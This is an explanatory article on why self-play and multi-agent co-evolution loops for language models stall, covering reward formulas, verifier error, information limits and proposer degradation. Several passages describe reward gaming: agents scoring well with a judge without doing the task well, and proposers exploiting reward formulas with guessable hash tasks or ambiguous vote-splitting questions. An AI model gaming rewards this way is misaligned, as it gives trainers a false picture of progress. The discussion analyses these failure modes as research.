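# Limits on self-improvement of language-model agents through self-play and multi-agent co-evolution

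## How language models train on their own interactions

In self-play, an AI model trains on material that it helps to produce. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to assign probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It first learns from text that people wrote. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better-scored answers more probable. People ordinarily supply the tasks for this stage, but in self-play the model produces the tasks, opponents or partners that it learns from. When several models, or several roles of one model, train together and each shapes what the others learn from, researchers call the process co-evolution.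 Many of these models work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps, for instance by running code and reading the result.

One reason to have language models write their own training tasks is that people can only write so many good ones. Another is that a model never earns a reward on a problem it never solves, so reinforcement learning cannot learn from it. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, a Stanford paper on theorem proving. A model that writes its own tasks could fill the gap between what it can already solve and what it cannot. But Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) review recent systems in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* and find that they often stall or get worse after only a few rounds.

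### One round of the loop

Liu and colleagues describe three roles in such systems. A proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and a verifier judges the attempts. One model can fill all three roles, or an ordinary program can be the verifier.

Suppose the proposer writes a short program that adds up the squares of the digits of a whole number, and asks the solver for a number that makes the program return 50. The solver makes eight attempts. It answers 17, 55 and 34 once each, and 25 five times. The verifier runs the program on each answer. The program returns 50 for 17 (1 + 49) and 55 (25 + 25), so those two attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The solve rate, written *s*, is 2/8, or 0.25.

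Next comes the update. The dominant methods are group-relative: they compare each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. From each reward *r* the algorithm subtracts the group's average, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread:

score = (*r* − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

With two successes in eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens (the pieces of text) in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these scores. Other solve rates give other scores:

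| Correct attempts out of 8 | Score of a correct attempt | Score of a wrong attempt | Average size of a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the solver learns nothing from the eight answers generated and checked. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The average size of a score is 2√(*s*(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the solve rate. It peaks at a solve rate of one half, which is one reason many designs reward the proposer for tasks of middling difficulty. A task with a solve rate of 0 in one round may still be within reach, since a solver with a 5% chance of success on each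 attempt will fail all eight about two times in three.

Bailey and colleagues' system shows a full round at realistic size. Its targets are 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each target still unsolved, the proposer writes one simpler, related statement. The solver then writes eight proofs for every target and every new statement, and Lean accepts or rejects each proof. The solver's update, which is simpler than the group-relative one, raises the probability of correct proofs only on statements with a solve rate of at most one half. The proposer is also trained. Its reward for a statement is 1 − *s*, or zero if all eight proofs failed or the statement was among the easiest 30% of its batch. Another copy of the model scores the statement for relevance and clarity, and the reward is scaled by that score.

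Training the solver with CISPO, a group-relative update, gave worse results. The solver's answers became nearly identical (entropy collapse), so it solved a given statement either every time or never, and the proposer stopped earning reward too.

### Where the reward comes from

The most dependable rewards come from running a program or checking a proof. Absolute Zero, for example, trains on short programs and runs them to determine the reward. These rewards come from outside the model, but they measure only what the check tests. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 statements that software had translated from ordinary mathematics, and dropped about a third because another model judged that translation errors had made them unprovable.

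A model's agreement with itself can also serve as the reward. R-Zero, one of the systems that Liu and colleagues review, treats the solver's majority answer as correct. This self-consistency reward needs no checker, and it can work when the solver is right more often than it makes any single mistake. In the digit example, however, the majority answer is 25, which is wrong. The correct votes are split because 17 and 55 are both right. Under group-relative scoring, the five attempts that answered 25 would each get +0.77, while the two correct attempts would each get −1.29, so the update would make the solver more likely to repeat its error. Liu and colleagues note that such rewards don't guarantee a better verifier, and that some systems occasionally use true answers to recalibrate it.

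Agents can also judge one another. CoMAS, for example, derives its rewards from discussions in which agents propose solutions and criticise them. Interaction rewards like these can be used for essays, plans and other work that no program can check, but they depend on the judge being right, and it may be easier for an agent to earn a high score from the judge than to do the task well.

### The precedent of AlphaZero

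Self-play is much older than language models. Arthur Samuel's work on checkers dates from 1959, and in the 1990s TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started from the rules of chess, shogi and Go and studied no human games. By playing against itself, it became stronger than the best existing programs in all three. Its opponent improved as it did, so it always had opposition at the right level.

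AlphaZero learned through self-play, so the quality of human games did not limit how well it could play. The hope is that language models could likewise improve beyond what human text can teach them. Bailey and colleagues cite the AlphaZero work when they write that for self-play algorithms, "in principle, nothing bounds their learning". Taken literally, this is too strong even for chess, because no player can do better than perfect play.

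The analogy with chess is weaker than it looks because a proposer and a solver are usually not playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A two-player zero-sum game such as chess has a Nash equilibrium that training can aim for, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by deviating alone. In Bailey and colleagues' system, a proposer gets no reward when the solver always fails, and gets the most when the solver proves its statement once in eight tries. For this reason, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the language-model version "Not Real Self-Play" in *Position*, the slides for their paper, and compare it to an automatic curriculum. If they are right, the theory of zero-sum games does not guarantee that the process leads to any particular outcome.

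The rules of chess also determine everything there is to learn about playing it, so a program with enough computing time could in principle work it all out from them. A Python interpreter determines what a given program returns, but it holds no information about which programs people need, or about medicine or law. And a chess program can always determine who won, whereas the verifier in a language-model loop may be a vote or another model's opinion. I think these last two differences matter most, because a loop can do without an opponent more easily than it can do without a correct signal about what it is supposed to learn.

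Hopes for open-ended progress are now often described as recursive self-improvement, but that phrase mostly refers to AI systems that do AI research. Such a system writes code, runs experiments and debugs the training of its successor, and it need not train on any task that it set itself. Google's statements differ on how far this has gone. In October its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", with some components becoming automated and humans still involved. On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He also credited investments chosen six or seven months earlier, as Morris (2026) reported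 in the *Financial Times* interview, which Al Bayan published in Arabic. The two accounts may be compatible, because companies define the term differently. Some count any feedback from AI on model improvement, and others only fully autonomous work, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Owen and Bye (2026) tested the more demanding kind in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had found, and the best efforts reached 15% of its gains. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that covers both self-training and automated research, adds that repeated optimization alone is not recursive improvement, which requires that gains make the system better at producing further gains.

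### Measuring improvement and its end

A common yardstick is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a task is correct. If each answer succeeds independently with probability *s*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

In practice nobody knows *s* exactly. Researchers therefore draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

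where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* answers that contain no correct one. For the digit task, with two correct answers in eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. A benchmark score is the average over its tasks.

The choice of *k* can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt. The first has the higher pass@1, 50% against 10%. At *k* = 100, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores close to 100%. Training can therefore make a model much more reliable without expanding the set of tasks it can solve at all, and pass@1 alone can't distinguish greater reliability from a larger set of solvable tasks.

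Comparisons between models should also account for how many attempts each model gets. Bailey and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model solved more of the target statements than a related 671-billion-parameter model did at pass@4, which allows four attempts per statement. But the smaller model's total counts every statement it had solved at least once in 6.3 million generations during training, while the larger model's four attempts per statement come to about 13,000 generations. The better evidence for self-play is that it also beat plain reinforcement learning and repeated sampling.

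Self-improvement reaches a *plateau* when further training brings no further gain. To show a plateau, researchers need scores on a fixed set of tasks over a stretch of training long enough to rule out slow progress. They can't rely on the solver's success rate on the proposer's tasks, because a proposer that keeps raising the difficulty can hold that rate at one half while the solver improves. Short runs can also mislead. Bailey and colleagues' system overtook STP, an earlier self-play method for Lean, only after about a million generations.

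In a *collapse*, further training makes the model worse, often worse than the base model (the model before self-play began). Evidence of a collapse has to include the base model's score on the same test and a decline that persists over several checkpoints, preferably in repeated runs. One low reading is weak evidence because measurements can vary between iterations. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on three kinds of coding task, for example, their estimate of how much learnable structure the self-made data contained swung sharply from one iteration to the next. Authors also use "collapse" for a different event, in which the proposer's tasks degenerate. In one of Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the proposer drifted into long, convoluted statements, but the solver still finished well above one trained with plain reinforcement learning.

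A *ceiling* is a level that a given loop cannot pass however long it runs. No finite run can show one directly, so researchers have to estimate it or argue for it. Bailey and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the share of targets solved so far:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the number of generations, *R*₀ the initial share, *C*mid the midpoint of the curve, *B* the speed of the approach, and *A* the ceiling that the curve nears as *C* grows without limit. They estimate that *A* is 7% higher for their self-play system than for reinforcement learning alone. The estimate changed by 1.1% when they dropped half the data points at random and fell by 1.6% when they left out the last 30% of the run, both much less than the 7% gap. The method assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. It also cannot detect a collapse, because the number of problems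 solved so far never goes down, so they separately tracked the solver's current pass@8 to make sure that it was still rising.

An estimated ceiling applies only to one training loop, with its particular model, update rule and source of tasks. Most published results come from models of 3 to 32 billion parameters trained for hundreds of steps. Bailey and colleagues held model size fixed, so their results leave open how a larger model would perform. Showing that a ceiling holds at every model size would require an argument about what information a loop can take in or create.

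## What a closed training loop can add in principle

There is a simple argument that a closed loop, which takes in no new outside data once it has started, cannot teach a model anything about the world. It uses Shannon information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write *W* for the facts of the world, *M*₀ for the base model and *M*ₜ for the same model after *t* rounds of training on its own outputs. The facts can influence *M*ₜ only through *M*₀, and a theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives

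*I*(*W*; *M*ₜ) ≤ *I*(*W*; *M*₀)

where *I* is the information that one thing carries about another. Suppose the base model gives equal odds to 1950 and 1951 as the birth year of some minor poet. It can write a thousand biographies of her, grade them and train on the best. Afterwards it may name one of the two years with complete confidence, but it has no better chance of being right than before. Adding a Python interpreter or a proof checker to the loop doesn't help, because neither contains any birth dates.

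The inequality ignores how much computation a task takes, though. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so in Shannon's sense anyone who has the number already has the factors. Finding them by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A model that practises factoring and checks its own answers could become much better at it without receiving outside information.

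In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) answer the objection by suggesting that a model contains "hidden knowledge" that takes a lot of computation to extract, and that self-training lets the model use it with little computation. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the apparent paradox to the standard definitions of information, which assume an observer with unlimited computing power. An observer with limited computing power can get new and useful information by processing old data.

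### Filtering answers with an imperfect verifier

Suppose a model gets a task right on 30% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 27 of the 30 correct ones and 21 of the 70 wrong ones, so 56% of the accepted answers are correct. Training the model until it produces correct and wrong answers in these proportions would raise its accuracy from 30% to 56% without using any reference answers.

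The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the ratio of correct to wrong answers:

new odds = old odds × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

Here each round multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3, so accuracy rises from 30% to 56%, then 79%, then 92%. Even a quite poor verifier raises accuracy as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers more often, accuracy falls.

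These figures assume that the verifier catches the same share of the remaining errors in every round, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that it always accepts the same 21 of the 70 wrong answers and always rejects the other 49. The result of the first round is unchanged, but every wrong answer left after it is one that the verifier accepts, so the false-positive rate rises from 0.3 to 1.

| How the verifier errs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
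|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, at the same rates every round | 30% | 56% | 79% | 92% |
| Always on the same wrong and the same correct answers | 30% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Always on the same wrong answers, but at random on correct ones | 30% | 56% | 54% | 51% |

The verifier is especially likely to miss the solver's errors when one model fills both roles, because a misunderstanding that leads the solver to a wrong answer can also lead the verifier to accept it.

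Filtering also can't help with a task that the model never solves, because there are no correct answers to keep. If the 30% is an average over ten tasks, three of which the model always solves and seven of which it never solves, even a perfect verifier leaves accuracy at 30%. When the chance of success is one in a thousand, the model needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of producing a correct answer to learn from. The way around this is transfer, where practice on tasks the model can solve improves its chances on those it can't. This is why Bailey and colleagues had their proposer write simpler statements related to the unsolved ones. Whether transfer happens has to be tested by experiment.

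### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this reasoning into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of the answers that a model *f* gives, and let *f*[*w*] be the same answers after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them. The generation-verification gap is

gap = *J*(*f*[*w*]) − *J*(*f*)

In the example, the gap is 56 − 30, or about 26 percentage points. One round of training gains at least the gap minus whatever the model loses by copying the filtered answers imperfectly. The gap can be zero because the model's answers are all equally good or because the verifier can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

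Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families by drawing 128 answers to each question in two mathematics benchmarks and having models grade them. The least-trained models, such as Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion, had no positive gap under almost every grading method, even though they answered some questions correctly. In larger models, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew with pretraining compute, at least for some grading methods. But when Song and colleagues repeated the cycle, the gap fell to zero within a handful of rounds, just as fast in more capable models, and the answers became less diverse.

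These models are old now, and stronger ones may have much larger gaps to use up. Most of those tested could not improve themselves at all on questions of fact. I expect that finding to last, because a model that doesn't know a birth year has no easier way to check one than to recall it.

Huang and colleagues call this process *sharpening*, which means training a model to give the answers that it already rates most highly. In their simplest version, the rating is the probability that the base model assigns to the whole answer. This is easy to compute for any given answer, but finding the answer with the highest probability can be extremely hard. A model writes one token at a time, and choosing the most likely token at each step may not produce the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and with B 40% of the time,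 followed by one particular continuation 90% of the time. Choosing the more likely opening, A, leads to an answer with a probability of 6%, while the most likely answer starts with B and has a probability of 36%.

One way to sharpen is to draw many answers, keep the one that the model rates highest, and train on it. Huang and colleagues prove that this works if the base model gives the best-rated answers enough probability for them to turn up in the sample. Another way is reinforcement learning with the rating as the reward and a penalty, of strength *β*, for moving away from the base model. The ideal result is

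new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + 1/*β*)

If a model gives one answer with 60% probability and another with 40%, setting *β* = 1 changes these probabilities to 69% and 31%, and setting *β* = 0.25 changes them to 88% and 12%. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can also find highly rated answers that ordinary sampling would miss.

In tests of seven models on six tasks, picking the highest-rated of 50 answers often beat choosing the most likely token at each step, so the ratings carried some information about correctness. But raising probabilities to a power never changes which answer is most likely. If that answer is wrong, like the majority answer 25 in the digit example, sharpening makes the model more likely to give it. Once the model always gives its most likely answer, this kind of training can no longer change its answers.

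### Fitting a curve to the plateau

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (ICLR 2026), Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to predict where such a loop will level off. They use lower uncertainty as a proxy for higher ability. The solver's uncertainty, *U*ₛ, is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to an answer it draws. The verifier's uncertainty, *U*ᵥ, is the same average for answers the model selects. To select an answer, the model draws 16, grades them itself, discards those with low grades and keeps the one it finds most probable for its length. It then trains on the selected answers.

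The driving force is the gap *G* = *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ. Sun and colleagues assume that both uncertainties fall at rates proportional to a quantity *E*, which grows with the gap:

d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −*αE*, d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −*βE*, *E* ≈ *kG* − *b*

Time *t* counts passes through the training questions (epochs), and *α*, *β*, *k* and *b* are constants to fit. (This *β* has nothing to do with the penalty above.) Because *α* is larger than *β*, the solver catches up with the verifier and the gap shrinks. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap alone, with the solution

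*G*(*t*) = *b*/*k* + (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*) e^(−*k*(*α* − *β*)*t*)

The solver's uncertainty follows a curve of the same shape, and its limit is

*U*ₛ(∞) = *U*ₛ(0) − [*α*/(*α* − *β*)] × (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*)

If the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.6, *α* is twice *β*, and *b*/*k* is 0.1, the solver ends at 0.4 and the verifier at 0.3. The solver improves past the verifier's starting level because the verifier improves too, but both still level off.

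Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten epochs of training on small Phi and Llama models, mostly on mathematics, and report that they explained more than 90% of the variation. That is weaker support than it sounds, because an exponential curve with a free starting point, speed and limit will fit almost anything that levels off smoothly. The formula for the limit also has the strange implication that, if the verifier's starting level stays fixed, a solver that starts out worse ends up better because its gap is larger. In the example, a solver that starts at 1.2 instead of 1.0 would finish at 0.2 instead of 0.4, and one that starts at 1.6 would finish below zero, which is impossible for this kind of uncertainty. The equations are therefore better suited to describing one run than to comparing models.

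A model can become less uncertain without becoming more accurate. In most of the experiments, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell. But when Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini trained on the harder mathematics dataset with true-or-false grading, accuracy began to fall after several epochs while uncertainty kept falling. Sun and colleagues suspect that the models were learning from their own confident wrong answers, which is the blind-spot problem again. They also found that pass@*k* fell slightly during training when *k* was large, and they suggest that this loss of variety contributes to the plateau.

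Their most practical experiment lets in a limited amount of outside data. For some questions, the model trains on an answer from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, in place of its own selected answer. The outside answers arrive in the first epoch, evenly across epochs, or in the eighth. The table gives the solver's accuracy on the training questions, in per cent:

| Model and dataset | Before training | Own answers only | Outside data early | Evenly | Late | DeepSeek-V3 itself |
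|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3 | 45.1 | 46.3 | 46.6 | 45.8 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0 | 49.2 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 60.5 |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 91.2 |

Outside answers helped on MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 was far ahead of what the small models achieved alone. They made little difference or slightly hurt results on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, where DeepSeek-V3 was barely ahead.

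Sun and colleagues conclude that the timing of outside data hardly matters. But their derivation assumes that each epoch receives only a small share of that data, while the early and late schedules add all of it at once. For Llama on MATH, adding the data early improved self-training by 4.3 points, compared with 2.2 points for adding it late. Since a question keeps its outside answer once it has one, data added early is also used for more epochs.

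### When the limit is a set of reference answers

For one family of self-play methods, theory gives the limit directly. In SPIN, a method from 2024, a model learns to prefer the reference answers in a fixed dataset to answers that its own previous version wrote. The previous version acts as the opponent, and the dataset supplies outside information from the start. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that this is a form of imitation learning. If every round of training finds the best possible solution, then

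*π*ₖ₊₁ ∝ *π*ₖ^(1 − 1/*β*) × *π*\*^(1/*β*)

where *π*ₖ is the model's distribution of answers after round *k*, *π*\* is the distribution behind the reference answers, and *β* sets how cautiously the model moves. Each round mixes a little more of the reference distribution into the model. When *β* is 2, the remaining distance to that distribution (its Kullback–Leibler divergence) at least halves every time. The process ends when the model answers just as the references do, because it then has nothing left to tell apart. If a judge's preferences replace the reference answers, a similar analysis leads to whatever behaviour the judge's preferences imply.

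Li and colleagues ran their own variant on Qwen3-4B, with 50,000 conversations as references. The model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose from 51.6 to 55.1, 56.7 and then 57.1 over three rounds. In a longer run, the average over four benchmarks levelled off after the third of six rounds. This plateau fits the theory, but it could have many other causes, and a benchmark average doesn't measure how closely the model matched its references. The result also doesn't carry over to loops like Absolute Zero, which have no fixed set of references to imitate.

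### Learnable information

If a closed loop can't add Shannon information, it would help to have a measure of what it *can* add. Liu and colleagues propose learnable information, meaning the structure in data that a particular learner could absorb and reuse. They take the definition from Finzi and colleagues, who call it epiplexity. Give the learner a limit *C* on its parameters and a limit *T* on its computation per prediction. Among all the predictors *P* within those limits, find the one that minimises

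|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, and the second is the number of bits needed to describe the data *X* given the predictor. When their sum is minimized, the first term is the learnable information and the second is what still looks random to this learner. A page of zeros has little of either, while a page of coin flips is almost all randomness. The most useful training data has a lot of structure that the learner could learn but hasn't yet.

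The same data can therefore contain patterns that one learner can learn from but that look like noise to another. A proposer can exploit this by choosing an input, running a program on it and asking the solver to find the input from the output. Running the program takes little computation, but recovering the input may take much more, so a weak proposer can set problems for a stronger solver. But if recovering the input is too hard, as it is for the functions used in cryptography, the solver sees only noise and learns nothing.

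Nobody can search through all possible predictors, so Liu and colleagues estimate learnable information from a training run:

learnable information ≈ Σᵢ [log 1/*P*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ) − log 1/*P*_final(*z*ᵢ)]

For each token *z*ᵢ, the estimate compares the token's surprisal when the model first processes it with its surprisal after training. A token whose probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2 contributes 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Training stops at the epoch where the sum of the estimate and the error on held-out data, both per token, is smallest, to avoid counting memorisation.

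In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues used Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program from examples. Three models proposed tasks, and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained on them. Writing programs from examples gave by far the most learnable information, and stronger proposers produced more of it than weaker ones. As solver size increased, learnable information rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues think the largest solvers had begun to memorise the data. Large pretrained models may also predict such tasks better before this training begins, which would lower the estimate even without memorisation.

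In the second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model went through nine rounds of self-play. On tasks that required finding an input, the solver's reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94, but the estimate of learnable information was about 49,000 bits in both the first and last rounds. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that rewards can rise without real progress.

The swings in the estimate are hard to interpret. For writing programs, the nine values in thousands of bits were 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77 and 474. The estimates for the other two kinds of task also jump between a low level and a high one. If the data really changed sixfold between rounds, some values would probably fall in between. More likely, the procedure stops at an earlier epoch in some rounds than in others, in which case much of the fluctuation comes from the measurement.

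Liu and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is to pass the solver's gains back to the proposer and verifier so that they keep up with it. The second is to give the model more parameters or more time to reason as the data gets richer. The third is to have the system look for outside documents relevant to its current failures, which means the loop is no longer closed. They diagnose the problem experimentally but don't test any of the remedies. They acknowledge that the first currently works only where answers are easy to check, and that the third requires a model to recognise what it doesn't know. They also caution that the measure has not yet been widely validated, and that data can be full of learnable structure that doesn't help with the task.

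### Starting from nothing

The strongest evidence that a closed loop can keep producing useful structure comes from models that begin with no knowledge. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trains two small networks from random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation, and the learner trains to predict the bytes that these programs print when run. Neither network trains on human text, images or sound.

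The generator needs a reward that leads it to useful programs. Rewarding difficulty would fail, because a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by printing random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead compare the direction in which new output would move the learner's weights with the direction in which those weights have moved over the second half of training so far. Output that the learner already predicts well would barely move the weights, and random output would move them in unrelated directions. The reward is high only when the output extends something the learner has been making progress on.

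They then tested the learner on real data that it had never seen, including web text, photographs, speech, melodies and computer code. Its error fell predictably with the computation *C* spent on self-play:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *E* is a floor that the error approaches, and *A* and *α* are fitted constants. For web text, *α* was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the error above the floor. Published values for models that train directly on text are between 0.05 and 0.10. Each kind of training approaches its own floor, and the floor is higher for a model that never sees text, so the higher *α* doesn't mean that a model learns text better from self-play than from text itself.

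The learner improved much more slowly when Cowsik and colleagues replaced the adaptive generator with programs drawn at random from the same language. In a test with 1-million-parameter networks, the error on web text was 5.3 bits per byte with self-play and 7.8 with random programs, where blind guessing scores 8. Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs that print Fibonacci-like sequences, while 164 million random programs included none. Cowsik and colleagues also trained new learners on programs from different stages of the run. Including later programs gave these learners more learnable information, by the measure that Liu and colleagues use, and improved their predictions on real data.

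Huang and colleagues explain self-improvement as the release of knowledge that pretraining had hidden in the model, but a network with random weights has no such knowledge to release. The learner's gains came from computation, that is, from running a very large number of programs and keeping the regularities that recur, such as copying, counting and nesting. Those regularities were already implicit in the rules of the machine, so the inequality behind the no-new-information argument still holds, but it doesn't usefully limit how much better the learner can get at prediction.

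The limit still holds for facts. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish universal structure, which many sources of data share, from contingent information, such as a poet's birth year. They accept that contingent information has to come from contact with the world. In their account, the floor is higher because these facts are missing.

The experiments are also small, with networks of fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers used real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, though not to train the weights. The learner still learned more about text and code from hand-designed artificial grammars than from self-play, although self-play was better for images and sound. Networks trained by self-play then learned faster from real data than networks starting with random weights. On audio, they needed 320 million tokens instead of 496 million, not counting the self-play itself,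 but most of their lead in accuracy had disappeared by the end of training.

Most self-play systems for language models start from a model already trained on a large part of the internet. That model has presumably learned much of this universal structure from human text, so it may gain far less from the same process. Cowsik and colleagues leave that question open.

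## How tasks are proposed and why they degrade

Cowsik and colleagues rewarded the generator in their experiment for output that extended what the learner had recently been learning. Proposers for language models usually get a cruder reward based on how often the solver succeeds. The success rate measures how hard a task is, but not whether the solver can learn anything useful from it. Over long runs, proposers tend to find tasks of the right difficulty from which the solver learns very little.

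### Rewards for difficulty

Absolute Zero rewards its proposer with 1 − *s* for a task with solve rate *s*, or nothing if the solver's attempts all fail or all succeed. In Self-play SWE-RL, the proposer plants bugs in software for the solver to repair. Its reward is 1 − 1.8*s*, or a penalty of 0.8 if the attempts all fail or all succeed. R-Zero has no outside check on answers, so it replaces the solve rate with *a*, the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes R-Zero's reward as the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*.

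| Reward when *s* (for R-Zero, *a*) is | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 (never occurs) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | −0.8 | 0.775 | 0.1 | −0.575 | −0.8 |

R-Zero's *a* can't be zero, because some answer always gets at least one vote. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the reward is also zero when *a* is below 0.3 or above 0.7. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty from the reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

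The digit task shows how far *s* and *a* can differ. In eight attempts, the solver gave the wrong answer, 25, five times and a right answer twice, so *s* is 2/8 and *a* is 5/8. Absolute Zero's formula would give the proposer a reward of 0.75, and R-Zero's would give it 0.375.

Self-play SWE-RL's reward is always 1.8 times Absolute Zero's, minus 0.8. A group-relative update removes such differences in scale and offset, so it would treat the two alike. Self-play SWE-RL's harsher-looking penalties matter only relative to other outcomes, such as the −1 it gives for a bug that fails its validity checks.

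Both formulas favour the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes do. How hard that is depends on the number of attempts, because a very hard task may well produce no successes and earn nothing. If each of *n* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, Absolute Zero's formula gives

expected reward = (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The first term is the average of 1 − *s* over all outcomes. The second removes the outcome in which every attempt fails, which would otherwise earn a reward of 1. With eight attempts, the expected reward is highest for tasks that the solver gets right 26% of the time. With 32 attempts, that rate falls to 11%, so more attempts push the proposer towards harder tasks. R-Zero's formula favours questions on which half of the solver's answers agree.

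All of these formulas count a lucky guess the same as a skilled solution. Suppose a task asks for the remainder when a cryptographic hash, a number the solver has no practical way to compute without running code, is divided by eight. A Python interpreter confirms that there is exactly one right answer, and the solver guesses it about one time in eight. The task looks hard but feasible, and it stays that way because the solver never gets better at guessing. A planted bug can have a similar effect if several repairs seem equally plausible and the tests accept only one. R-Zero's reward is even easier to exploit because a question doesn't need a right answer. A question with two reasonable readings can split the votes evenly and earn the maximum reward.

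### STP, the forerunner

Researchers first met this problem in theorem proving, where the proof checker at least rules out false statements. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) presented Minimo in *Learning Formal Mathematics*. Its proposer aims for statements that are hard for the current solver but still provable within its search budget. Minimo learns from scratch and ran for five rounds. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) started from pretrained models and ran for about fifty rounds, so they had to take more care over what the proposer was learning to write.

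STP, a self-play theorem prover, was designed to get past the plateau of expert iteration, a method that alternates between generating proofs and training on the correct ones. At one checkpoint, 2.5 million attempts at 79,000 unproved statements produced only 131 correct proofs, so those statements gave the solver almost nothing to learn from. By contrast, the solver proved at least 47% of the statements that STP's proposer wrote.

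STP's proposer receives a theorem that the solver has already proved, the proof, and a lemma used in it, and writes a related statement. From the fact that 1 + *x*² ≤ (1 + *x*)² for *x* between 0 and 1, for example, it produced the claim that (1 + *x*)^(2*n*) ≥ 1 + *x*^*n*. The solver makes 32 attempts at each new statement. STP then trains the proposer on the statements that pass these tests:

- The solve rate is above zero and at most 1/4.
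- The proof uses the given lemma.
- The statement is not among the 20% with the shortest proofs relative to their own length. This "elegancy filter" removes long statements that turn out to have short proofs.

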